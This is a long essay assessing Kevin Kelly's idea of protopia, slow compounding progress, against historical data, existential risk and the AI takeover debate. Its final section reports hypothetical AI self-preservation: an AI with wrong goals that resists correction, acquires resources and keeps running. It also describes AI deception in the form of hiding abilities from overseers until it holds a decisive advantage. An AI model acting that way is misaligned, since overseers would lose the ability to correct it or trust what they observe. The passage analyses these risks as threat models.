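# Protopia: Kevin Kelly's idea of slow progress and its bearing on AI risk

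## What Kevin Kelly means by protopia

Protopia is Kevin Kelly's word for a future that gets slightly better each year while producing new problems. He contrasts it with utopia, a perfect society, and dystopia, a ruined or oppressive one. Kelly is an American technology writer who helped launch Wired magazine in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999. His best-known book on the subject is *What Technology Wants* (2010), much of which began on his blog, The Technium.

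"The technium" is also Kelly's name for all technologies as one interdependent, evolving system. In Kelly and Myers (2010), *What Technology Wants*, the transcript of a talk he gave on the day the book came out, he shows his mobile phone and says that nobody in the room could make one, and that it probably needs a thousand other technologies. Those need others in turn, like species in an ecosystem. Kelly thinks the whole system has a little autonomy and tends toward complexity, diversity, specialization and more choices, though he says it "wants" these things only in the way a plant wants light.

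Reagle, reviewing *What Technology Wants*, reads the technium as deterministic and points out that Kelly bases it on a view of progress in biological evolution that Kelly himself concedes is unorthodox. A reader can reject the technium and still accept protopia. But the supposed drift toward more choices matters later, because Kelly also uses choice to judge whether things have got better.

### The post of May 2011

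Kelly's post *Protopia* is partly an answer to critics who kept calling him a technological utopian. He says that he does not believe in utopias, that every utopia has flaws that keep it from becoming real, and that he has yet to come across one he would want to live in.

Kelly thinks a dystopia is possible but unlikely, and that it is far easier to picture than a good world, whether as the last man on earth or a world under robot overseers. He argues that lawlessness doesn't last. Organized crime takes over from the outlaws and becomes a corrupt government, and the big bandits suppress the small ones because disorder cuts into their income. He says real dystopias look more like the old Soviet Union than like *Mad Max*. This is a good argument that lawless collapse would be short-lived, but it doesn't rule out a dystopia like the Soviet Union, which lasted about seventy years.

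Kelly instead expects protopia, a state that is better today than it was yesterday, though perhaps only a little. He says it is much harder to visualize than utopia or dystopia, because it contains as many new problems as new benefits and it is hard to predict how the working and broken parts will interact.

In the second half of the post, Kelly complains that people have become so aware of the downsides of inventions, and so let down by old utopian promises, that they no longer imagine any future they would want to live in. He challenges the reader to name one science-fiction future that is both plausible and desirable. He blames part of this "future-blindness" on the idea of the Singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving technology changes the world faster than people can foresee, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to stop picturing the next hundred years. He hopes the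 blindness is a phase. By 2023 he had taken up the problem himself. Conversations with Tyler's *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech* (2023) gives his next project as the "Hundred Year Desirable Future".

Kelly dates the word to 2011, but some press accounts put it a year earlier. According to a March 2023 New York Times article, quoted in Leonhard's *Kevin Kelly's Protopia*, Kelly introduced the concept in *What Technology Wants*. The mix-up is understandable, because that 2010 book already contains the idea. Eklof (2024), in *Protopia*, an address to a Unitarian congregation, dates the post to May 19, 2011, and quotes page 74 of the book, where Kelly argues that people make progress if they create just 1 or 2% more than they destroy. Kelly (2007) had made the same argument in nearly the same words in *That We Will Embrace the Reality of Progress*, a short piece for the online magazine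 Edge.

### What the essay of July 2026 adds

The 2011 post has about a paragraph on protopia. Kelly did not publish what he calls his best case for it until July 2026, when he noted that he had talked about protopia for over a decade without ever writing out a description.

In Kelly's protopia, each year is perhaps 1 or 2% better than the last. He credits the compounding of these small gains with roads, libraries, laws, literacy and medicine. He also argues that ruin is easy to imagine because there are millions of ways to break a thing and only a few ways to get it right.

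Kelly also changes his case against utopia. In 2011 he described utopias as flawed fictions. He now argues that progress depends on new problems, because without them people would have little reason to improve anything and the world would stagnate. People also disagree about what matters and keep changing their minds, so one person's utopia would become a prison for another. In his account, each solution creates new problems, and he says protopia does not reduce the number of problems at all.

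Kelly thinks the world improves in the sense that people gain more choices. Three hundred years ago, most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or maybe a blacksmith or a baker. People today can be chefs, mathematicians or web designers, and next year the list will be slightly longer. He therefore advises people to expand options and avoid shrinking them, so he considers war a step backward and spending on science a step forward.

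### Why equal problems and benefits can still leave a gain

In *The Technium*, an interview with Edge, Kelly (2014) argues that a new technology can be slightly good on balance even if it brings as many problems as it solves. His example is a stone hammer, which can be used to kill or to build. Even if the hammer increases the power to do harm and the power to do good equally, Kelly thinks it also creates a choice between them that did not exist before. He calls this choice "an unalloyed good" and thinks it makes the overall effect very slightly positive. He grants that technology sometimes eliminates older choices, and claims only that it adds more than it removes over the long term.

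Kelly's argument assumes, without defending it, that having a choice is worth something in itself, however anyone uses it. People mostly value a choice for what they can get by it, but in the hammer example the goods and harms have already canceled out, so only the value of having the choice could remain. Many people do think freedom is worth having for its own sake. Someone still has to say how much it is worth, and to whom, since the person harmed by the hammer did not gain an option. In the talk in Kelly and Myers, he puts the surplus at a tenth of a percent, with no measurement behind the figure.

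Kelly also wavers on how the problems and benefits compare at the start. In 2011 he says protopia contains "as many" new problems as benefits, but in 2014 he says a technology creates "almost as many" problems as it solves. If the 2014 version is right, there is a net gain even before considering choice, and Kelly doesn't need the hammer example to show one. Cook (2018), in *Technological optimism*, reads Kelly in this simpler way, as describing ten steps forward and nine steps back.

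Kelly's evidence that people value added choice is migration. In 2007 he wrote that behavior was the only evidence of the 1% improvement, and he pointed out that people leave villages for cities, even for slums, while hardly anyone goes the other way, although a plane ticket would be enough. This is decent evidence that the migrants expect to be better off, though some of them are fleeing war or have lost their land. Kelly's own favorite counterexample, the Amish, is a bigger problem for his argument. He admires these American religious communities, which restrict technology, and he says in the 2010 talk that very few of their young people leave for good, even after a period of living as outsiders do. They have tried a life with more choices and gone back to one with fewer. Kelly replies that they give up a lot, because an Amish girl will be a housewife and an Amish boy will never be a mathematician.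 That is true, but they seem willing to accept those limits, and their choice to stay is behavioral evidence of the kind he asked for.

### One percent a year, and 51 against 49

A quantity that grows by a fraction *r* each year is (1 + *r*)^*n* times as large after *n* years. At 1% a year, it grows to about 2.7 times its original size in a century, and at 2% to about 7.2 times. Over three centuries the multiples are roughly 20 and 380, so the difference between "one" and "two" percent, which Kelly tends to mention together, matters a great deal. The tenth of a percent that he offers as a minimum in 2007 and 2010 adds only about 10% in a century.

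So far this is ordinary compound interest, and it supports Kelly's main point that a change too small to notice in one year can transform a society in a few generations. But Kelly also says that progress only requires people to create 1% more than they destroy each year, and that the world can therefore be 49% bad and 51% good. These are three different measures. A growth rate compares this year's total of good things with last year's. The 1% margin compares what people create with what they destroy within a single year. The 51 to 49 split describes the proportions of good and bad at one moment.

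Creating 1% more than is destroyed is much slower progress than growing by 1% a year. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a society wears out or destroys 5% of everything good it has each year and creates 1% more than that, or 5.05%. Its stock grows by 0.05% a year. After a century it is 5% better off, whereas growth of 1% a year would have made it 170% better off. To grow by 1% a year, it would have to create 6%, a fifth more than it destroys.

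A snapshot of how much of the world is good doesn't fit protopia either, because a world could stay 51% good forever, or be 20% good and improving fast. A share also can't compound for long. If the good part of the world started at 51% and grew by 1% a year, it would reach 100% in about 68 years, and that would be utopia, which Kelly says is impossible. Only something without a ceiling, like income or the number of options open to people, can keep compounding.

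The confusion goes back to the 2007 piece, where Kelly writes that the world gets 1% better "day in and day out" and, shortly after, that it creates 1% more than it destroys "each year". Improving by 1% a day would make the world nearly 38 times better in a year. The inconsistency would hardly matter in a piece meant to encourage people, except that it makes the claim sound much weaker than it is. Many people would agree that the world is slightly more good than bad, but steady growth of 1% a year in the total good is a demanding standard, and nothing like it happened for most of history.

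### The historical record

Kelly says in the 2026 essay that the improvement of 1 or 2% "shows up in every measurement" of safety, health, longevity, rights, literacy and opportunity, especially over the last 300 years. Anyone can check this against long-run data.

Our World in Data's *The world is awful. The world is much better* (2018) reports that until the 19th century, around half of all children everywhere died before adulthood. In 2021, 4.4% died before the age of 15. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts average life expectancy worldwide at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden estimate income per person back to 1820, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from the endpoints, assuming that child deaths began to fall in 1800.

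| Measure | Start | End | Implied change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children dying before 15 | about 50% (1800) | 4.4% (2021) | −1.1% | Our World in Data |
| Children surviving to 15 | about 50% (1800) | 95.6% (2021) | +0.3% | Our World in Data |
| Life expectancy at birth | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) | +0.7% | Our World in Data |
| Income per person, 2011 dollars | $1,174 (1820) | $14,700 (2016) | +1.3% | Bolt and van Zanden |

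Kelly is right about the direction, and the gains are enormous, but the yearly rate is not consistently 1%. The first two rows describe the same children, but the rate is 1.1% if we count deaths and 0.3% if we count survivors. Life expectancy rose by less than 1% a year, and it is as natural to read that series as a gain of four months per calendar year, which is not compounding. Income fits best, though its growth was uneven, at about 0.8% a year from 1820 to 1950 and about 2.3% from 1950 to 2016. Our World in Data's *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady* finds growth of roughly 2% a year from 1994 to 2024, interrupted only in 2008–09 and 2020, which fits the idea of protopia very closely.

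Average income cannot have grown 1% a year for much longer than Kelly's three hundred years, because earlier generations would have earned too little to survive. Bolt and van Zanden put bare subsistence at $694 a year in the same dollars. If income had grown 1% a year to reach $14,700 in 2016, it would have been below subsistence before about 1709. Human Progress' *Global income is rising* cites older estimates in which the 19th century alone brought more than twice the gain of the previous eighteen centuries. By those estimates, income less than doubled between the year 1 and 1800, whereas growth of even 0.1% a year would have multiplied it by six.

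A defender of Kelly could say that laws, libraries and know-how accumulated during those centuries without making the average person richer. That seems right, but the defender would then have to give up the yearly percentage, since no one has measured how fast laws and libraries improve. The income series supports a claim about only roughly the last two hundred years.

### Whose progress, and by what measure

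None of these series measures choices. Longer lives and higher incomes do give people more options, so they are fair stand-ins, but Kelly's own measure has no data behind it. It also nearly guarantees his conclusion, because he believes that technology as a whole drifts toward more choices, and he counts more choices as improvement. The Amish, as he describes them in a video for Big Think, judge a new device by whether it will keep their communities together, and some inventions fail that test. Cook makes a related point on a smaller scale, that an innovation can be an improvement by the criteria most people care about and still be worse for some purposes. The best reply is that people with very different values agree that children's deaths are bad, and the child mortality series does not depend on anyone's theory of choice. That reply is harder to extend to every kind of progress, and even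 Our World in Data concedes in a footnote that progress covers a number of fundamental matters and "obviously not all".

In 2007 Kelly claimed progress for everyone on the planet "in aggregate and on average", but an average can rise while many people gain nothing. On Bolt and van Zanden's estimates, income per person in East Asia was $1,089 in 1820 and $1,122 in 1950, so several generations lived and died there with almost no gain while incomes in Western Europe tripled. East Asian income then grew fourteenfold between 1950 and 2016, and life expectancy has more than doubled in every region of the world. In Niger, which has the highest child mortality today, about 14% of children die, whereas half once did even in the luckiest places. These gains answer the charge that progress belongs to a few regions, but they came too late for someone born in China in 1830. Our World in Data's *GDP per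 capita* also still shows average incomes in rich countries more than 50 times those in the poorest.

Progress has sometimes reversed. Eastern European income per person fell by 13% between 1990 and 2000. Income in sub-Saharan Africa was slightly lower in 2000 than in 1980. Famine under China's Great Leap Forward, the AIDS epidemic and the Rwandan genocide all cut life expectancy sharply in the places they affected. Kelly does not deny these reversals, but he says that compounding over decades can overcome even terrible wars and disasters. The record mostly supports him. Eastern European income nearly doubled in the decade after 2000. Human Progress' *Life expectancy is returning to pre-pandemic levels* reports that world life expectancy, which dropped during the COVID-19 pandemic, was back at its 2019 level by 2022. But Kelly accepts that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding.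 The historical record can only include disasters that left survivors to record them, so past recoveries are weak evidence about a disaster that allows no recovery.

The older figures are also uncertain. Bolt and van Zanden grade their 1820 income estimates as moderate or low in quality for every region. Errors in those estimates could change the yearly rate by a few tenths of a percent, but they could not turn a twelvefold rise into a decline.

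### A forecast, an aim and a method

Kelly uses the word in three ways, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Kelly sometimes uses protopia as a forecast. In 2007 he says flatly that tomorrow will be slightly better than today, and in 2011 he writes, "I think our destination is neither utopia nor dystopia". The long-run data series can test this forecast, and a lasting decline would refute it.

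At other times Kelly treats protopia as an aim. The 2026 essay urges readers to "Aim for Protopia", and in the Big Think video Kelly insists that he is describing wishes and scenarios, "not a prediction". If the next fifty years went badly, slow improvement might still have been the right thing to want. A critic would have to offer a better aim or show that this one does not help people choose. Kelly thinks people are more likely to build a decent future if they can first picture one, and he cites the *Star Trek* communicator, which inspired people to make what became the smartphone. He also argues that a world without problems would be a bad place to live. Two centuries of rising income are little evidence for or against either argument.

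In its third sense, protopia is a method of steering. Kelly writes in 2026 that the long view is "how we steer": people watch what their inventions do, compare the new harms with the old ones, and invent remedies. In the video he compares optimism to a car's engine and pessimism to its brakes, and says a driver needs both. The historical gains support protopia in this sense only to the extent that watching and correcting produced them, which can't be established from the data series alone. Unlike the other two senses, this one also requires harms to become visible while there is still time to address them.

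## How protopia treats dangerous technology

Kelly expects every invention to do some harm, and he thinks people can deal with most of it once it appears. In the 2026 essay, he describes steering as a cycle in which people watch an invention in daily use and invent a remedy for its harms. The remedy has side effects, so people start watching again. He also expects more powerful inventions to do more harm. In *What Technology Wants*, he states as his "first law of technological expectation" that the more a technology promises, the more damage it could do.

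### Industrial farming and DDT

Kelly's fullest example is industrial farming, which solved the problem of subsistence farming. Tractors, fertilizer and commercial seed made food cheap and abundant, which lengthened lives and gave people the leisure to invent other things. But industrial farming also created what Kelly calls "a storm of immense problems": monocultures of about five staple crops, heavy use of drugs, pesticides and herbicides, soil damage, and dependence on cheap oil. His remedy is to add a layer of small, specialized local farms, worked by migrant laborers or nimble robots, on top of the industrial system.

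In 2010 this remedy was still a guess. Kelly admitted that alternatives able to feed the whole world were hard to imagine, and he expected oil-based farming to remain the largest producer for decades. A known harm can therefore last a long time before the cycle corrects it. People can tolerate that delay when the harm builds slowly and they are eating well in the meantime.

The insecticide DDT went through the cycle faster. Farmers sprayed tons of it on cotton, biologists blamed it for making some predatory birds reproduce less, and the United States banned it in 1972. Kelly thinks the ban was a mistake, because spraying DDT inside homes had cut malaria by 70% in the 1950s and the disease came back when the spraying stopped. He would have ended its use on cotton fields and kept it for use indoors. But governments reached something close to this through regulation. According to Research Money's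 *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, the Stockholm Convention of 2001 permits restricted use of DDT against disease-carrying insects.

Both examples follow the rule that the cure for bad technology is better technology. Kelly compares this to thinking, where the right response to a lousy idea is a better idea, and nobody would suggest that people stop having ideas. In the Big Think video, he says that the solution to problems caused by new technologies "is not less technology".

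### The proactionary principle

Kelly turns this attitude into a procedure called the proactionary principle, which tells people to try a new technology, watch it and correct it in use, instead of holding it back until someone proves it safe. The transhumanist philosopher Max More drafted it in 2004 with ten component principles. In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, Kelly reduces them to five:

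1. Anticipate. Imagine as many horrors as glories, and ask what would happen if everyone had the thing for free.
2. Keep testing for as long as the technology is in use.
3. Rank the risks, including natural ones and the risks of doing nothing, and put proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones.
4. Put harm right quickly, with compensation in proportion to the actual damage.
5. Find a harmful technology a better use, and don't prohibit it.

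Kelly argues against the precautionary principle, which he describes as a demand that people show a technology to be harmless before anyone adopts it. His best argument is that early tests can't find the harms that matter most. People worried at first that car engines would blow up or that brakes would fail. The bigger harms of pollution, deaths of people outside the car, and long commutes appeared only when there were hundreds of thousands of cars. He adds that precaution ignores what people lose by waiting and the new hazards that safety measures create. For example, asbestos is toxic, but so are most of its substitutes.

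Kelly is right about cars, but he is unfair to the precautionary principle. He says every version requires proof of safety, but the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which he quotes as the original, only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. A government could follow that and still let people try almost anything. His objections work against a stricter version he also quotes, which would prohibit any activity that might do significant harm unless its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

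His ranking of risks is a bigger problem. Nobody can prove in advance that a technology will kill everyone, so a rule that puts proven threats first will always rank extinction near the bottom. Compensation doesn't help either, since nobody would be left to receive it. More's own wording, as quoted in *Proactionary principle*, is better because he asks for measures proportionate to both the probability and the magnitude of an impact, so a small chance of an enormous loss would still count.

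### Can anyone ban a technology?

Kelly prefers redirection partly because he thinks bans fail. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he looked for every official ban on a technology by a nation, religious group or culture in the last thousand years, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships of exploration. Most were short or only partly effective. In 1299, for example, officials in Florence banned bankers from using Arabic numerals, while the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them. Kelly plots the length of each ban against the year it began, finds that bans have been getting shorter, and concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements".

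But his chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began in 1950 could have lasted at most about sixty years by the time Kelly published his book, while one that began in 1400 could have lasted six hundred. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if bans still lasted as long as they used to. Leaving out bans still in force also removes the most successful cases.

CIS (2025) discusses past and present bans, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country ratified it, and the ozone layer has recovered significantly. Kelly names Freon, one of these chemicals, as an invention that went wrong, yet he writes that the shrinking nuclear stockpile is the only worldwide relinquishment that seems to be working. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that heavy regulation can stop one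 industry, as with new American nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, while the rest of society keeps progressing.

Kelly could reply that nuclear power kept growing elsewhere, by 2% a year worldwide when he wrote the book, and that refrigerator makers had substitutes for Freon. That leaves him with the weaker claim, probably true, that a ban rarely eliminates something people badly want and can't replace. Even then, a delay might be very useful if it gives people time to prepare.

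### The Amish and the mobile phone

The Amish refuse some technologies, and they have a procedure for doing so. Kelly explains in The Technium's *Amish Hackers* that a device has to hold the community together and keep it separate from the outside world. The Amish turned against owning cars after noticing that drivers went shopping and sightseeing in other towns instead of visiting friends and the sick.

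The Amish refuse new technology by default, but an enthusiast can ask the bishop for permission to try something. The bishop may agree on condition that the enthusiast gives it up if the community decides it is doing harm, and everyone then watches how the trial goes. Credit cards failed this test when some farmers overspent and needed their families' help to get out of debt, and the elders ruled against the cards.

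The Amish were slow to accept mobile phones. Neighbors already shared telephones in small shanties at the end of a driveway, where the long walk discouraged gossip. Kelly heard that the first people to ask for mobile phones were two ministers who also worked as contractors, and that the bishops let them keep the phones in their drivers' vans. This seemed to work, so others followed. In *Look Who's Talking*, Rheingold (1999) reported that the phones were causing an uproar, and ten years later Kelly found the Amish still deciding. In 2023 he said in Conversations with Tyler that they had generally accepted them, often as flip phones. Amish families were moving around the country to buy cheap farmland, and the phones kept them in touch with relatives. Each parish decides for itself, and some people still object. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt quotes an Amish inventor with patents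 and a state-of-the-art machine shop who wants no mobile phone for himself or his family.

Kelly concludes from the example of the Amish that people should judge technologies by experience, with explicit criteria, and decide together. He thinks everyone else is "good at trying first, not good at relinquishing", and he doubts that a society with many different values could learn to give up technologies as a group.

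Kelly holds that the arrival of a technology is inevitable, but that people can choose its character and how they use it. The Amish, for example, decided whether they would own cars but had no say in whether cars would exist. They also buy their metal, kerosene and solar panels from the society they keep at a distance. Kelly can therefore say both that people can't ignore new technology and that they will always be able to opt out, although a critic in The New Atlantis calls this a contradiction. Still, some Amish groups have refused to own cars for about a century, which is awkward for his claim that prohibition does not work.

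The Amish are also more cautious than Kelly's use of them suggests. He estimates that they live about 50 years behind other Americans, and he notes that by then a technology's benefits and drawbacks are clear. The Amish can therefore learn from what happened to other Americans, but humanity as a whole has nobody ahead of it to watch. Refusal also protects the Amish only from harms that fall on a technology's users, such as credit card debt, whereas a nuclear war could kill people in communities that refused to build nuclear weapons.

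### When the compounding stops

Kelly's argument that dystopias don't last depends on bandits surviving to impose order, so it doesn't apply to a nuclear war that kills everyone. It covers lawlessness, but not existential catastrophes, which are events that kill humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

Kelly seems to accept this in 2026, when he names an asteroid strike and a nuclear world war as events that could interrupt the compounding. He wants institutions and worldwide cooperation to prevent such disasters through asteroid tracking, nuclear monitoring and "hundreds of other systems". Acting before the harm occurs is a large exception to trying things and fixing them later. Kelly doesn't say how much people should spend on prevention, or whether they should delay a technology when the institutions aren't ready.

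Suppose the world's value grows by a fraction *g* each year, but each year there is also a chance *p* of total ruin, which would reduce that value to zero forever. The expected value after *n* years is then [(1 + *g*)(1 − *p*)]^*n* times today's value. The table shows this multiple after a century.

| Yearly improvement | Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives | Expected value |
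|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 2.70 | 2.45 |
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 1.11 | 1.00 |

A 1% yearly chance of ruin cancels the expected gain from a century of 1% yearly improvement. A 0.1% chance leaves most of that gain, but it would cancel the whole gain if the world improved by only 0.1% a year, a rate Kelly has suggested is enough. Cutting the yearly chance of ruin from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the expected value after a century by about 2.5, so prevention is then worth about as much as progress.

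These probabilities are only illustrations. Kelly says only that the chance of a dystopia in our lifetimes is "greater than zero". The expected value also makes the bad case look milder than it is. The value of 0.99 combines a 37% chance of a far better world with a 63% chance of nothing at all, but it could be mistaken for a world much like today's.

### Bostrom's urn

The calculation keeps the risk constant, but new inventions could raise it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and he points out that people cannot un-invent a technology.

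Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Eventually extortionists, nihilists or curious people would have destroyed many cities.

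Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from some such events. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

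This is the strongest objection to Kelly's method, partly because Bostrom shares many of his premises. Both men think that inventions have so far done more good than harm and that dangerous knowledge is very hard to suppress. If bans only postpone a technology, someone will eventually try out the black ball, and trying it out would cause the disaster.

Kelly comes close to this problem when he writes about technologies that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and computer viruses. He admits that copies are hard to take back and that their speed makes them harder to test and correct. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had called on scientists to give up the most dangerous of these technologies. Kelly proposes a "try-atorium" instead of a moratorium, and says that high-risk technologies "need more chances" to show their strengths, because prohibition drives them underground.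 His worry about prohibition is reasonable, but there are no more chances after an irreversible mistake. Kelly is more careful about his own choices, and said in 2023 that he would be very hesitant about heritable genetic changes and would wait to see how other people got on with them.

The best reply on Kelly's behalf is that new technology also removes risks. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom thinks a general defense would need. It adds that a state with that much power might itself become a danger.

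One commenter objects that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, while defenders have to protect people everywhere, all the time. The author answers that the outcome depends on cost, so a vaccine at $1 a dose might beat a virus that costs $5 per infection. That seems right, provided people have the vaccine before someone releases the virus.

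The order of invention therefore matters, and delaying a technology could save people, even though Kelly considers a ban that only delays it a failure. Bostrom suggests some limited measures of this kind, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs to buy a synthesis machine. Kelly could accept that without giving up protopia, since he already supports nuclear monitoring, but he would have to drop his advice to try out every new idea immediately.

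## Kelly's argument against an AI takeover, and the replies

Kelly's way of correcting harms takes time, and many people who worry about AI think there won't be enough time. The AI doom argument is that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans in nearly all mental work, would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. It assumes that companies will build such an AI. An AI can be highly capable without being humane, so its goals will match human ones only if its makers get the training right, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents people from changing its goals. An AI with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction, and it could outthink the people trying to correct it.

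In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is mental work, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a still better machine, and so on. This loop might produce a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. Kelly's cycle of problem and remedy would then fail. People still had the power to reduce the worst harms of driving when they came to understand them, even though there were already many millions of cars, but they might not have that power over AI after a fast takeoff.

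The method could also fail in a slow takeoff. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written against Kelly, argues that an AI with the wrong goals would try to hide its abilities until it had a decisive advantage. People could watch it for years without seeing anything to correct.

Protopia therefore needs a reason to expect that AI won't develop this way. Kelly had offered several in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, where he says that belief in a takeover depends on five assumptions that have no evidence.

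### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kelly's main claim is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. He thinks this is as wrong as the old ladder of evolution. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to consist of many alien kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything.

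The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, replies that one thing can be better than another on every dimension. Playing center field takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all three. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gives a reply in *Human Compatible* (2019) that doesn't require superiority on every dimension. He says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them.

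Russell's reply is hard to answer, because it doesn't require an AI to be best at every mental task. An AI could be worse than a squirrel at remembering where acorns are and still be dangerous if it were far ahead of humans in planning, persuasion and engineering.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend Kelly's premise more carefully than he does. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them, so any single score for intelligence is arbitrary. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few humans would make. They think this is much more likely than an AI that beats people at practically everything.

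But they also argue that a bizarre mistake alone is no evidence that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, since humans fall for optical illusions. Anyone who waits for AI to become humanlike in all its abilities before worrying about it could therefore miss a dangerous system. The many-dimensional view may well be true, but it gives little reassurance about a takeover.

Current models are uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. As Kelly would predict, a single score hid a large difference in useful ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts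 and had trouble picking out the key findings. Yet two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

Felten's conclusion is more favorable to protopia. He thinks that if machine intelligence stays many-dimensional, machines will surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. That would give people some time, provided the dangerous abilities don't come early.

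### General minds and copied minds

Kelly also says that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. He sees human thinking, which evolved to keep one species alive, as one specialized kind among many possible kinds. An AI built to do everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs but worse at each than a specialized tool.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel built on this in a 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. He starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorems, according to which any algorithm that does better on one class of problems must do worse on another. Hoel admits that the theorems cover all possible problems, including unlikely ones, so he relies on a looser principle from evolution. No organism could hunt better than a pack of orcas, tolerate more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria and also beat every other species in that species' own niche.

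But most of the problems the theorems cover never come up in practice. One commenter tells Hoel that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. *There are no free lunches* adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what a strict trade-off would predict. Much of the human brain's capacity also evolved for getting along in a group, and a machine could give up that ability in exchange for others.

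Hoel has since added a note saying that single AI systems can now do very well across multiple tasks. He expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. This is a substantial retreat from 2017, when he used the division of labor among narrow AIs, with one flying the plane and another filtering spam, to illustrate how intelligence works.

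Kelly's third claim is that only something like living brain tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. Computer scientists hold that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time, but Kelly points out that real computers have limited amounts of both. He also argues that the closer the tissue gets to a human brain, the more sensible it becomes to have a child instead, which takes nine months.

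Kelly may be right about exact copies. But as Felten says, a superintelligence doesn't have to be like a human, only outperform one. Kelly uses aircraft to show that artificial minds will be alien. Birds inspired people to fly, but the aircraft they built had propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying unknown in nature. Aircraft are also much faster than birds, so Kelly's example supports Felten's point about outperforming humans.

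### Limits, and whether AI ability doubles

Kelly next argues that intelligence must have limits, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity do. He asks why people assume the limit is far above human intelligence, and suggests humans might already be at the maximum.

He offers no evidence that the limit is close. As Hoel's commenter also points out, the speed of light limits every machine, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards. *There are no free lunches* gives reasons to think the human limit is specific to animal biology. A larger brain uses more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons in the cortex could not be much smaller without starting to fire at random, and signals between distant parts of the brain are slow. Machines have different limits, which, according to the post, will probably matter only once AI is far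 ahead of people.

Kelly had a better argument about growth. In 2017 he said that neither he nor the experts he asked had any evidence that AI was doubling in power at a regular interval, and that only the inputs were growing exponentially. Even Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, told him that exponentially growing effort was adding levels of ability one at a time.

Researchers now have a measure that does double regularly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each AI's results, in effect

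p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

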